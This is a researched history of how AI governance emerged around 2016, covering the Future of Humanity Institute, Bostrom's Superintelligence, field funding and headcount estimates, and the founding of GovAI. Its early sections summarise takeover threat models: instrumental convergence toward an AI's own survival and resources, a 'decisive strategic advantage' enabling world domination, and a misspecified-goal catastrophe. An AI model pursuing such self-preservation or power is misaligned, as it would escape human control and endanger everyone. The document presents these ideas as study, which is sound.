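# How the field of AI governance emerged around 2016 and what its first researchers tried to establish

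## What had happened by 2016 that made AI governance look urgent?

AI governance means the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI), and also the study of them. It became a named research field around 2016, when a handful of people, most of them at Oxford or Yale, began to ask how governments, companies and the public could cope with AI far more capable than any that then existed. Economists, lawyers and ethicists had been writing about automation, privacy and autonomous weapons for years. The new researchers worried instead that machines might outperform people at nearly everything, perhaps within decades, and that hardly anybody was preparing for it.

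The field developed alongside AI safety, the technical effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend and avoid serious harm. Allan Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, the field's first research agenda, distinguished safety, which concerns how engineers build AI, from governance, which concerns the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. Dafoe wanted the people in charge of advanced AI to have the incentives, time, training and organisational home they need to act for the benefit of humanity. A laboratory that can test a dangerous system but skips the tests because a competitor is close behind has a governance problem, however good its safety research is.

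Until about 2017, insiders mostly called the subject "AI strategy", meaning the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI. Transformative AI is AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power, on a scale that Dafoe compared to the nuclear or even the industrial revolution. Superintelligence, a stronger notion, is AI that is vastly better than humans at all important tasks.

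### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist. It began as a three-year project. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalled that FHI at first had only three salaried researchers besides the director, who sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. The researchers mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs or devices that sharpen thinking.

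In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risks, the dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The chapter on AI unexpectedly grew until it became the whole book. FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011. Demis Hassabis spoke there. His new company, DeepMind, would later build AlphaGo.

Many of the readers who later acted on the book came from effective altruism, which Ough describes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* as a movement that tries to quantify and maximise the good that people do. Toby Ord, one of its founders, worked at FHI. Many effective altruists were also longtermists, who held that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. If the future may contain far more people than the present, even a small cut in the risk of extinction is very valuable. Ben Garfinkel, who entered AI governance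 at about this time, recalled in Anderljung and Garfinkel's *Fireside Chat* that by 2016 a good fraction of longtermist concern was about AI. People who weren't longtermists could share this concern, since a catastrophe in the next few decades would harm people already alive.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) started from an observation that the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Bostrom took expert opinion to give human-level machine intelligence a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, though it could also arrive much earlier or much later.

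How sudden would the change be? Bostrom's answer rests on a simple formula, which *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group that the researcher Katja Grace ran on the book, reproduces:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. At first human developers supply the effort. Past a "crossover point" the system supplies most of it, so each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next. If recalcitrance stays constant and the effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, growth is exponential, but if recalcitrance rises steeply enough, progress becomes very slow. Bostrom called a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and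 fast if it took minutes to days. He could not rule out a slow transition but thought the quicker kinds quite possible. Parliaments and treaty negotiators can act over decades but can do very little in days.

In a quick transition, the leading project might pull so far ahead that nobody could restrain it. Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Readers debated the idea in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One offered the American atomic monopoly of 1945 as an example. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a huge territory and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany, and would hardly have collapsed after losing a few cities. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that very fast changes in capability would bring a decisive advantage, particularly if they surprised the world,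 but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

A winner would still have to control what it had built, and Bostrom expected that to be hard. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Miles Brundage's 2015 review of the book, set out the two claims behind this expectation. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine need not be benevolent. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival and more resources. Together, the claims imply that a small error in specifying the final goal could be disastrous. Stuart Armstrong of FHI gave the example of an AI ordered to keep people safe and happy that entombs everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Bostrom compared humanity's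 position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, with the difference that humans get to make the first move.

Competition makes the control problem worse. Bostrom modeled each team's performance as its capability minus a penalty for its safety precautions, so a team that takes more care is more likely to lose. Grace's group discussed this model in *Superintelligence 28*, and the notes correct it on one point. If precautions did nothing but lower performance, no team would take any, even without a race. But a team gains nothing from winning if it destroys the world, so in many versions of the model competitors still take some precautions, though fewer than everyone would want. The problem still resembles a tragedy of the commons, because each team keeps the gain from its own carelessness while everyone shares the risk, and technical research alone cannot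 fix that.

Brundage reported several early objections to the book. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate skills, with no single improvement that would raise them all, so one project was unlikely to outrun the rest of the world. Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up, which weakens the link between effort and progress in Bostrom's formula. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, suspected that growing complexity might stall AI progress. These objections are reasons to doubt that the transition would be sudden or have a single winner, but they do much less to weaken the worry about control, or the worry that rivals will skimp on safety in a slower and more crowded contest. Brundage concluded that Bostrom had shown that the matter deserved serious research but had not settled it.

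Brundage found the book thin on politics. Bostrom recommended collaboration between AI projects and proposed a "common good principle" that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, but he did not explain how to get competing firms to cooperate. Brundage also questioned the assumption that safety and performance conflict, since customers might reward careful companies and many researchers might care about safety anyway. Political scientists and economists could work on questions like these, but in 2014 almost none did.

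### Puerto Rico, the first grants and OpenAI

*Superintelligence* sold well and was read by powerful people. According to The New Yorker's profile *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, Bill Gates recommended the book, and Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The profile also observes that people who saw no problem with AI tended to work in the field.

Some of those people were changing their minds, or at least speaking up. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe recalled that few AI researchers were then explicitly committed to AI safety. He repeated a story that a doctoral student and a supervisor ran into each other at the conference, neither having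 known that the other was interested in the subject. The anecdote is second-hand, but it fits the scarcity of funded work on AI safety at the time.

Musk then gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. According to Brundage, $1.5 million of it was to go to a centre that Bostrom would direct. By Sandberg's account, FHI researchers received $1.8 million in all from the institute's first round of grants. These were large sums for a group that had relied on short-term funding for a decade. Bostrom's new centre, the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, opened in 2016, and its name shows that he meant to study strategy as well as engineering.

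In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that promised to share its work with the world. Altman, too, had admired *Superintelligence*, calling it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. So two prominent people who had taken the warning seriously now backed another developer of the technology. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) asked whether such openness would help. He thought it mostly would in the short term, because free code spreads useful techniques at little cost. He worried more about the long term, because open code and open science could bring competitors closer together around the time advanced AI arrives. In a tight race, a developer may be unable to win if it uses any safety method that slows its work or makes its system perform worse. Sharing safety techniques had no such drawback. The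 paper was an early work of AI governance, though it wasn't called that, because it traced how a choice that real laboratories were making would affect their incentives.

### AlphaGo

Go is a two-player board game with far too many possible sequences of moves for a computer to search them all, and for decades programs played it badly. Bostrom reported in 2014 that the best programs had reached the level of a very strong amateur and were gaining about one rank a year. At that rate, he wrote, they might beat the human world champion "in about a decade".

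Less than two years after the book's publication, a computer program beat one of the strongest Go players in the world. The program, AlphaGo, came from DeepMind, by then part of Google, and combined search with neural networks that had learned from human games and from playing against itself. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion. Lee Sedol of South Korea looked at those games and expected to win his own match "by a near landslide", but he lost it in March 2016. In *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom (2017) put Lee's forecasts on a slide beside his words from the match, including "I am in shock".

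The Go result was better evidence about forecasting than about general intelligence. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that progress in Go had surprised people because a company put a lot of talent and resources into the problem without outsiders noticing, and not necessarily because of a technical breakthrough. Anyone who extended the old trend was assuming the old level of effort. Dafoe also cited the Atari game Frostbite. Programs could barely play it from 2013 to mid-2015, and extrapolating in a straight line would have put human-level play between 2050 and 2100. By the end of 2015, researchers had published programs that reached it. Dafoe acknowledged that progress was steadier in other games, so the examples show that sudden jumps happen, but not how common they are.

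AlphaGo could only play Go. Bostrom himself had warned in 2014 against reading too much into such feats, because people had once thought that grandmaster chess would require general intelligence, and a narrow algorithm proved to be enough. Outside games, the AI of 2016 could recognise faces at border crossings, take dictation, answer simple questions on a phone, and translate well enough for a reader to get the gist. No system understood language as an adult does or had much common sense, and robots struggled in any setting that engineers had not arranged for them. By December 2026, AI systems converse fluently, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

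The match moved Dafoe, among others, to act. He was then a professor at Yale who worked on peace between great powers and, as the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* puts it, on "reputation and honour as motives for war". He was already interested in AI. As an undergraduate he had read the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose graph of computing power rising past that of the human brain struck him as crude but hard to dismiss. He later wrote a master's thesis on whether technology determines the course of societies. One of its cases was nineteenth-century Japan, whose rulers wanted to keep the outside world away, but American warships and foreign trade made that impossible. Similarly, a country or company that would rather develop AI slowly may not be able to if its rivals move quickly.

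For years Dafoe had told friends not to worry about AI because machines were still worse than humans at Go, and he planned to take up the subject after getting tenure. He called the game his "canary in the coal mine", and when AlphaGo mastered it he decided that he could not wait. This was a weak argument for alarm, since Go was his own yardstick and a machine that masters it is not necessarily close to running a country. It was a better reason to stop postponing the work, because AlphaGo had publicly undermined his assumption that he had time.

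Governance trailed safety by about two years. Dafoe's explanation was that AI researchers were closer to the technology than social scientists and policymakers, so they saw the problem first. At the Future of Life Institute's next conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, several people said that AI strategy was about where AI safety had been at the time of the Puerto Rico conference. By then Dafoe had contacted Bostrom and begun working with FHI.

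## How few people were working on AI safety and governance in 2016?

In a conversation with Anderljung, Ben Garfinkel recalled that "almost no one" in 2016 was working on AI safety or thinking about the long-term challenges of governing AI. He was speaking several years later, and people who join a small field early may remember it as smaller than it was. But figures for funding and staff mostly support his recollection. If "AI safety" means work aimed at preventing a catastrophe from very advanced AI, a few dozen people did it full-time in 2016, and perhaps ten had paid jobs in strategy.

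### The money

The best count from the period is Farquhar (2017), *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, written for the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations "explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence". He included projects that described themselves this way or that people in the field pointed out. Where only part of an organisation's work qualified, he estimated the share. He also tried to record money in the year it was spent, not when a donor announced it.

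| Spending, in millions of dollars | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Technical safety at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Technical safety at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 |
| AI strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

Total spending rose by 87% in 2015 and by 100% in 2016, multiplying by 3.75 over the two years from a very low base. According to provisional figures from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, equity deals with AI startups were worth about $5 billion in 2016. That is about $760 for every dollar in Farquhar's total, and it excludes anything Google or Facebook spent on their own research.

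In 2014 nearly all the work was done at two organisations, FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit with a technical research programme that put little emphasis on deep learning. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes. Most of these programmes must have been tiny, because the organisations spent an average of about $130,000 each on them, and Farquhar assumed that a single safety researcher cost a company $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing.

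The number of people grew more slowly than spending. Several key researchers moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI during these years, and Farquhar estimated that such a move could raise the cost of a person's work roughly tenfold without changing the work. Companies accounted for a third of the increase in spending between 2014 and 2016. The university figure is uncertain because Farquhar had no accounts for each project funded by the Future of Life Institute's first grants, which were awarded in 2015. He assumed that the grantees spent nothing that year, 37% of the money in 2016 and the rest later. If they started spending sooner, some of the growth shown for 2016 happened in 2015.

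### The people

MIRI was the largest technical group, with seven research fellows at the end of 2016 and a budget of $1.75 million, as much as the whole field had spent two years earlier. DeepMind probably came second, with the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers. Most of them had joined at the very end of the year, and Farquhar based the number on anecdotes about hiring, not on information from the company. OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, probably had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 full-time staff.

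These four laboratories had between 10 and 14 safety researchers in total. That count excludes the technical staff at FHI and the university researchers on Future of Life Institute grants, many of whom worked on safety only part-time. If each university researcher cost $100,000, which is only a guess, the grants would have paid for about a dozen more people. A plausible total for technical safety is therefore 25 to 35.

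Fewer people worked on AI strategy. FHI, with its new Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, was the only large-scale group. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had worked on AI strategy for longer than most but was much smaller, and Yale had a "Global Politics of AI" team forming, whose members were mostly paid little or nothing. Farquhar did not count strategists, but spending gives a rough estimate. MIRI's budget comes to $250,000 per research fellow, and at that rate the $1.5 million spent on strategy would have supported six people. If Oxford academics cost less, the number may have been ten or so. Volunteers like those at Yale barely show up in a survey of budgets, which therefore understates the effort going into governance more than that going into safety.

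### Why strategy lagged

Strategy's share of the field's money fell from 46% in 2014 to 23% in 2016. Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his table shows them rising from $0.93 million to $1.5 million, or 61%. The 20% figure is closer to the 2015 increase of 16%. Whether the 2016 increase was 20% or 61%, strategy grew more slowly than technical work, which almost doubled, but the gap may have been much narrower than the survey's text suggests. Farquhar's forecast for 2017, which he called "a very loose guess", was that strategy would grow by 43% and technical safety by 21%.

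Farquhar attributed this to the route into non-technical work, which was harder to specify and improve. A student who wanted to do technical safety research could take a doctorate in machine learning and pick a question from a published agenda, such as the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Someone who wanted to work on strategy had no obvious degree to take, and no research agenda until Dafoe's appeared in 2018. Farquhar suggested a master's or doctoral course at an existing university. He warned that without more non-technical staff, the field might lack advice for policymakers on long-run strategy, and safety teams might not even communicate well with each other.

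Garfinkel's own career fits this account, since years after he started, his highest qualification was still an undergraduate degree in an unrelated field. Markus Anderljung, who worked on recruitment for the same group, said in their conversation that since 2016 the field had not managed to build institutions with "clear pathways for people". He estimated that there were probably fewer than a dozen junior research jobs a year in long-term AI governance. Garfinkel thought at the time that at least a few dozen people should be thinking about the long-term applications of AI, and that nearly that many were.

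Still, budgets alone can't show that a shortage of trained people caused the lag, because donors may have preferred technical projects. The Future of Life Institute's grants, the largest new source of money, mainly funded small technical projects, and a foundation that wants more strategists can pay to train them. The two possible causes also reinforce each other, since few people prepare for jobs that nobody funds.

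Outreach was smaller still, at $170,000 in 2016. Farquhar thought organisations were deliberately holding back because they feared presenting the subject to the public in a harmful way.

### Later headcounts

Nobody published a full census of the field in 2016, so later estimates for that year are reconstructions. The most detailed is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which updated a count from 2022. McAleese listed every organisation he could find, with its founding year and an estimate of its full-time-equivalent staff. He based the estimates on team pages, LinkedIn and each group's publications, and called the numbers intuitive guesses.

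| FTE staff | Technical | Non-technical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 300 | about 100 | about 400 |
| 2025 | about 600 | about 500 | about 1,100 |

The charity 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, made an estimate at about the same time as the one in the first row, and the two agree. *New 80,000 Hours estimate* (2023) put the number at about 400 people, three quarters of them in technical research. The 90% confidence interval ran from 200 to 1,000, so the close match is partly luck. The charity thought another 800 people might work in complementary roles.

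In his 2022 report, McAleese estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but in his 2025 report he put the number for that year at over 100. When a reader asked why, he said he had added organisations to the list and changed how he estimated staff numbers for earlier years. He had previously assumed that each organisation had one worker in its founding year and grew linearly to its present size. In the 2025 report, he assumed that each organisation had been its present size since it was founded.

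DeepMind shows the effect of the new rule. It opened in 2010 and has 30 safety researchers on the 2025 list, so McAleese's model counts 30 there in 2010 and 30 in 2016, when Farquhar found three or four. The model also counts 15 at OpenAI in its first year. The organisations on the list that existed by 2016 add up to 108 people, which accounts for the new estimate. Applying the old straight-line rule to the new, longer list gives only about 34, so nearly all of the increase comes from the change of rule.

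The lower figure is also closer to what people remember. A reader who was in the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were researching existential risk from AI that year, and McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high. Another reader noticed that the revisions always went upwards and suggested that the current totals might be 50% to 100% too low. That could be true of the recent numbers, since large companies employ people who work on safety only some of the time, but the upward revisions are a poor reason to raise the estimate for 2016.

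Non-technical staff rose from a quarter of the total in the 2022 count to 45% in 2025. Part of the increase is real, because governments began hiring. The UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, all founded in 2023 or 2024, account for 85 of the non-technical staff on McAleese's list. The number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar also rose, from 45 to over 300, although use of the label may have grown faster than the work.

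Part of the increase from 100 to 500 in three years probably comes from counting more kinds of organisation. The increase implies growth of 71% a year, while McAleese's fitted model has non-technical staff growing by about 30%. The 71% figure is likely too high, since the 2025 list also includes groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose work ranges far beyond catastrophic risk. The 30% figure is likely too low, because the new rule overestimates how many staff young organisations had in their early years.

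For 2026 the estimates are further apart. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column on how AI companies staff their safety work, Olson (2026) suggested that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would mean a few hundred. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that "only a few thousand people" are working on the most important challenges from AI, a much wider category that includes the misuse of AI to seize power. In spring 2026 a contractor for MATS Research, which trains safety researchers, tried to find the staff and spending of every organisation in the field. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) left the totals for a formal report that MATS was expected to publish later in the year, but explained why counting is hard. One person held senior positions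 at four organisations and could be counted four times. Contractors, including the writer, were not on any organisation's list. Some charities devoted perhaps a fifth of their effort to AI and the rest to pandemics or global health.

Funding has grown far more than staff. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from the grantmaking platform Manifund, lists about $550 million in grants for 2025, of which $400 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Farquhar's 2016 total, excluding the companies, was about $5 million, so the increase is roughly a hundredfold. The comparison is loose because the digest lists grants while Farquhar recorded spending, and because the digest counts some money twice when one funder passed it to another.

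### Work outside the counts

These numbers depend on who counts as working on AI safety. Farquhar left out mainstream computer scientists who studied verification (proving that a program does what its specification requires), auditing or transparency for reasons other than AI safety. He acknowledged that some of this research might prove relevant, but he could not tell how much or find budgets for it. Security and fairness research mostly fell outside the survey for the same reason.

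Under a broad definition, the field was much larger. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counted about 30,000 articles related to AI safety from 2017 to 2022. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* includes work on algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples that a system learns from. Output grew by 315% over the period. If it grew at a steady pace, about 2,200 of the articles date from 2017, far more than a few dozen people could have written. ETO estimated that safety still made up only 2% of all AI research. It left out articles published only in Chinese.

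Garfinkel was therefore right about the work he had in mind, but would have been wrong about safety as ETO defines it. The narrow definition suits a count of the people preparing for machines that outperform humans, because a researcher who removes gender bias from a hiring tool usually isn't doing that. But it makes the field look more isolated than it was. Someone worried about losing control of an advanced system could borrow methods for testing and explaining ordinary ones, and far more than a few dozen people were working on those methods.

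The same choice affects the count of governance researchers. Farquhar excluded near-term AI policy, though he noticed many people from outside the safety community moving into it. They were still producing fairly little work, and he found even less on medium-term problems, which fall between those of existing systems and those of superintelligence.

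## How was the Centre for the Governance of AI founded?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of the volunteer group at Yale led by Allan Dafoe. Dafoe moved the group's work to FHI in Oxford and directed it until 2021, when GovAI left the University of Oxford and became a non-profit under Ben Garfinkel. The group changed its name twice over this period.

| Year | Name | Home |
|---|---|---|
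| 2016 | Global Politics of AI Research Group | Yale University |
| 2017 | Governance of AI Program | FHI, University of Oxford |
| 2018 | Center for the Governance of AI | FHI, University of Oxford |
| 2021 | Centre for the Governance of AI | Non-profit outside the university |

### From Yale to Oxford

Garfinkel was a founding member of the Yale group. The foundation Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Yale, totalling $299,320, for research on the global politics of advanced AI. The money was for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences. It also went towards Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance while he did part of the research at FHI over the following year, which helped to move the project to Oxford.

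FHI suited the work better than an ordinary department. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that almost all the political scientists he had spoken to thought the subject important, but that some branches of the discipline preferred statistics and experiments, which are hard to apply to the future. Ough reports that researchers at FHI did not have to teach and felt less and less pressure to publish in the usual academic ways. Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program, which Sandberg says eventually became the institute's largest team.

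In 2018 the programme became a centre. According to GovAI's 2018 annual report, the new name was a way of "signalling our growth to date" and the growth still to come. The team remained at FHI under Dafoe's leadership. GovAI calls him its founder, though its *Team* page also credits Jade Leung, then a doctoral student at Oxford, with helping to co-found and lead the centre.

GovAI has given two years for its founding, 2016 and 2018. Its website has used 2018, when the group took its present name, and listed the Yale group and the Oxford programme as predecessors. In GovAI's annual report for 2025, Garfinkel wrote that the founding was "ten years ago", counting from the start of the Yale group (GovAI, 2026). The 2016 date is better for a history of the research, since Dafoe and Garfinkel carried on the same project from Yale to Oxford, and the 2018 date is better for a history of the institution.

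### How big was it?

At the end of 2018, GovAI had five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, often in residence, from institutions such as Yale and ETH Zurich. Leung and Markus Anderljung had recently joined as project managers and together filled 1.5 full-time posts.

Dafoe gave a larger number in an interview with Wiblin and Harris published in May 2018, saying that "almost a dozen of us" were working on the governance of AI. He seems to have meant everyone involved, whereas the annual report counted only the full-time core. A photograph in Sandberg's history, captioned with the programme's launch, shows nine people, including Bostrom, who ran the whole of FHI, and Tanya Singh, who worked in operations. The two counts also date from different times. Dafoe probably gave the interview in late 2017, since he referred to the technology of the day as "2017 AI" and had just returned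 from the first meeting of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed forum. If so, he was already calling the group a centre before 2018.

GovAI reported that its core team grew from seven researchers in 2019 to nine in 2020, and its group of affiliates and collaborators from 16 to 21. Most of the affiliates had jobs elsewhere, so counting them as staff would greatly overstate the centre's size.

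### Early funding

The largest sum in the 2018 annual report was £13.3 million, which Open Philanthropy had awarded to FHI as a whole. This was more than ten times what the entire field spent on AI strategy in 2016. Sandberg called the donation behind the award the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI. But FHI never spent much of the money, because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped it altogether.

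GovAI itself received $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund gave another $250,000 for joint work with the political scientist Baobao Zhang. MIRI spent $250,000 per research fellow in 2016, and at that rate the two grants would have covered about two years of one person's work. So FHI's general funds probably paid for much of the team.

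After GovAI left Oxford, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $2,537,600 over two years to build the field of AI governance through research and by training people who wanted to enter it. By July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, a little over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a little over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy had supplied almost four fifths of that total. GovAI no longer answered to a philosophy faculty, but losing Open Philanthropy's support would have put it in serious trouble.

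### Students, volunteers and fellows

The first recruits had hardly any job advertisements for AI governance researchers to answer. When Wiblin asked how people could get in, Dafoe said it "in part looks like sending an email to someone", perhaps Carrick Flynn.

Flynn had a law degree from Yale, but Bostrom recalled in Sandberg's history that Flynn came to FHI and volunteered for "initially the lowest-level office tasks". By 2018 he had written a paper with Bostrom and Dafoe on what policymakers should aim for if superintelligence arrives.

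Garfinkel joined the project as a student. His first degree was from Yale, though one published transcript wrongly gives it as Oxford. He followed the project from Yale to FHI, did research there, began a doctorate at Oxford in 2019 and was running GovAI in 2021. Leung managed projects while finishing a doctoral thesis on who had controlled aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography as each matured. She completed it in 2019, and hers was the first doctorate to come out of the centre.

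These careers show how quickly a newcomer could take on responsibility in a field with almost no senior people. They also show that informal routes favour people who already know someone at the right university or can afford to work for nothing. These routes also take up a lot of existing staff's time. Dafoe told Wiblin that he and his colleagues had plenty of ideas but that talks, events and community building had left too little time to develop them.

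In 2019 GovAI started a fellowship with open applications. More than 250 people applied and GovAI accepted five. Whatever had held back work on AI strategy in 2016, many people were interested in it by 2019. Some applicants may not have been able to do the work, but GovAI had seven researchers and could not have supervised many more fellows even if every applicant had been excellent.

### Leaving the university

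Dafoe's next job prompted the break with Oxford. He had been informally advising Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, and in 2021 he had the chance to take a senior post at the company. He later told 80,000 Hours that an adviser inside a company understands its decisions better and can reach more of the people who make them.

GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* explains that Oxford would not let Dafoe hold both posts, which he had to do for the centre to remain an Oxford research centre. GovAI therefore decided to become a non-profit. It had already considered setting one up, which would have much lower administrative costs, and most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks anyway.

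Sandberg wrote more bluntly that the centre left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty administration". The faculty had stopped FHI from hiring and raising money in 2020, months before GovAI left. GovAI's announcement did not mention these restrictions, but several FHI researchers still needed the university's approval to take part in the new organisation, so GovAI had good reason to be tactful.

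The two accounts complement each other. Dafoe's job explains when GovAI left but not fully why, since someone else might have run a governance group at Oxford. Finding that person would have been hard, though, while FHI could not hire freely. GovAI's report for 2021 also suggests that the restrictions mattered. Garfinkel wrote there that leaving had given the centre more flexibility in hiring and fundraising, both of which the faculty had frozen, and that it had raised $3.8 million to support its work in the coming years.

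GovAI left the university but stayed in Oxford, where it was sharing a building with FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism when it announced its relaunch. Garfinkel became acting director and Dafoe became president, an advisory role. For some time, the Centre for Effective Altruism was GovAI's fiscal sponsor, meaning that it took legal responsibility for GovAI, which was not yet a registered charity. According to GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* policy, the sponsor's trustees had authority over GovAI, whose own advisory board could only make recommendations. GovAI is now a registered American non-profit with a British subsidiary.

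Dafoe's move also raised a question about the centre's independence, because the announcement had said that he would stay on as a co-leader. A reader asked how a centre co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies, since DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation, and that people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of related decisions, such as whether to publish a ranking of how responsible the laboratories were.

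Staying out of individual decisions would not have settled the matter, because a leader also influences which subjects a centre takes up. But the final arrangement went further than the first plan. Dafoe did not become co-leader, and Garfinkel had the final say on important decisions. GovAI also had a policy of not accepting money from private companies. One donor in 2021 asked to remain anonymous, which made it harder for outsiders to check that GovAI was following the policy, though GovAI said the donor was a non-profit funded from outside the AI industry.

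### What happened to FHI

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was still part of the university when the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring. FHI's closing statement dates the freeze to 2020, and Ough places the hiring freeze late in that year. FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. The university occasionally negotiated exceptions, but senior and junior researchers left and FHI could not freely replace them. By June 2022, when Singh left, the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

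The former staff whom Ough interviewed believed that the faculty meant to stifle the institute. They had a joke unit, "the Oxford", for the work of reading and writing 308 emails, which was what it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. In another case, FHI had to give up a plan to expand its COVID-19 forecasting because the university could not easily accept the donation offered.

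Oxford has said little in its own defence. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied with the statement it had already issued, which began: "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research". The statement recognised FHI's contribution to an emerging field but did not explain the decision. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* reproduces a statement to Daily Nous, a blog about academic philosophy, that called the decision "difficult". Chris Timpson, who had chaired the faculty since 2018, declined to be interviewed. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI.

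Some of the evidence for the university's side comes from former institute staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the university's email system. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, which left the faculty paying the monthly bill. In his resignation letter in August 2021, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's programme for young researchers, told Bostrom that he delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

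The Global Priorities Institute, which studied some of the same subjects as FHI in a more conventional academic style, was still running in the same faculty in 2024. That makes it less likely that the faculty simply disliked big questions about the future. FHI had outgrown the faculty and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. The faculty judged work by articles in leading journals, so it had little reason to put up with the trouble of hosting it.

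A scandal made matters worse in January 2023, when Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, and concluded in August that it did not consider him a racist and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university later told him that the email had played no part in the closure. The freeze had begun more than two years before the email came to light.

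In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. GovAI had left three years earlier, and the closure suggests what might have happened to its team had it stayed. FHI's leaders had also discussed leaving Oxford or moving to the Faculty of Physics, but many of them valued the connection with the university. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

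### GovAI in 2026

In late 2026 GovAI lists 60 people on its team page, not counting affiliates and board members. Fewer than half are researchers. The others include research managers, recruiters, event organisers and operations staff, which reflects how much of GovAI's work is now training people. Garfinkel is executive director, and Anderljung, who arrived in 2018 as a project manager, is principal researcher. Dafoe is an affiliate and is not on the board. None of the four board members works for an AI company, but all had earlier ties to GovAI or FHI.

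GovAI opened a new office in London in 2025 and planned a larger presence in Washington for 2026. In 2025 it ran fellowships in both cities for the first time and took a record 74 full-time fellows, almost 15 times as many as in 2019. The fellowships last only three months, so they are not the steady junior jobs that Anderljung once found scarce, but former participants have gone on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute.

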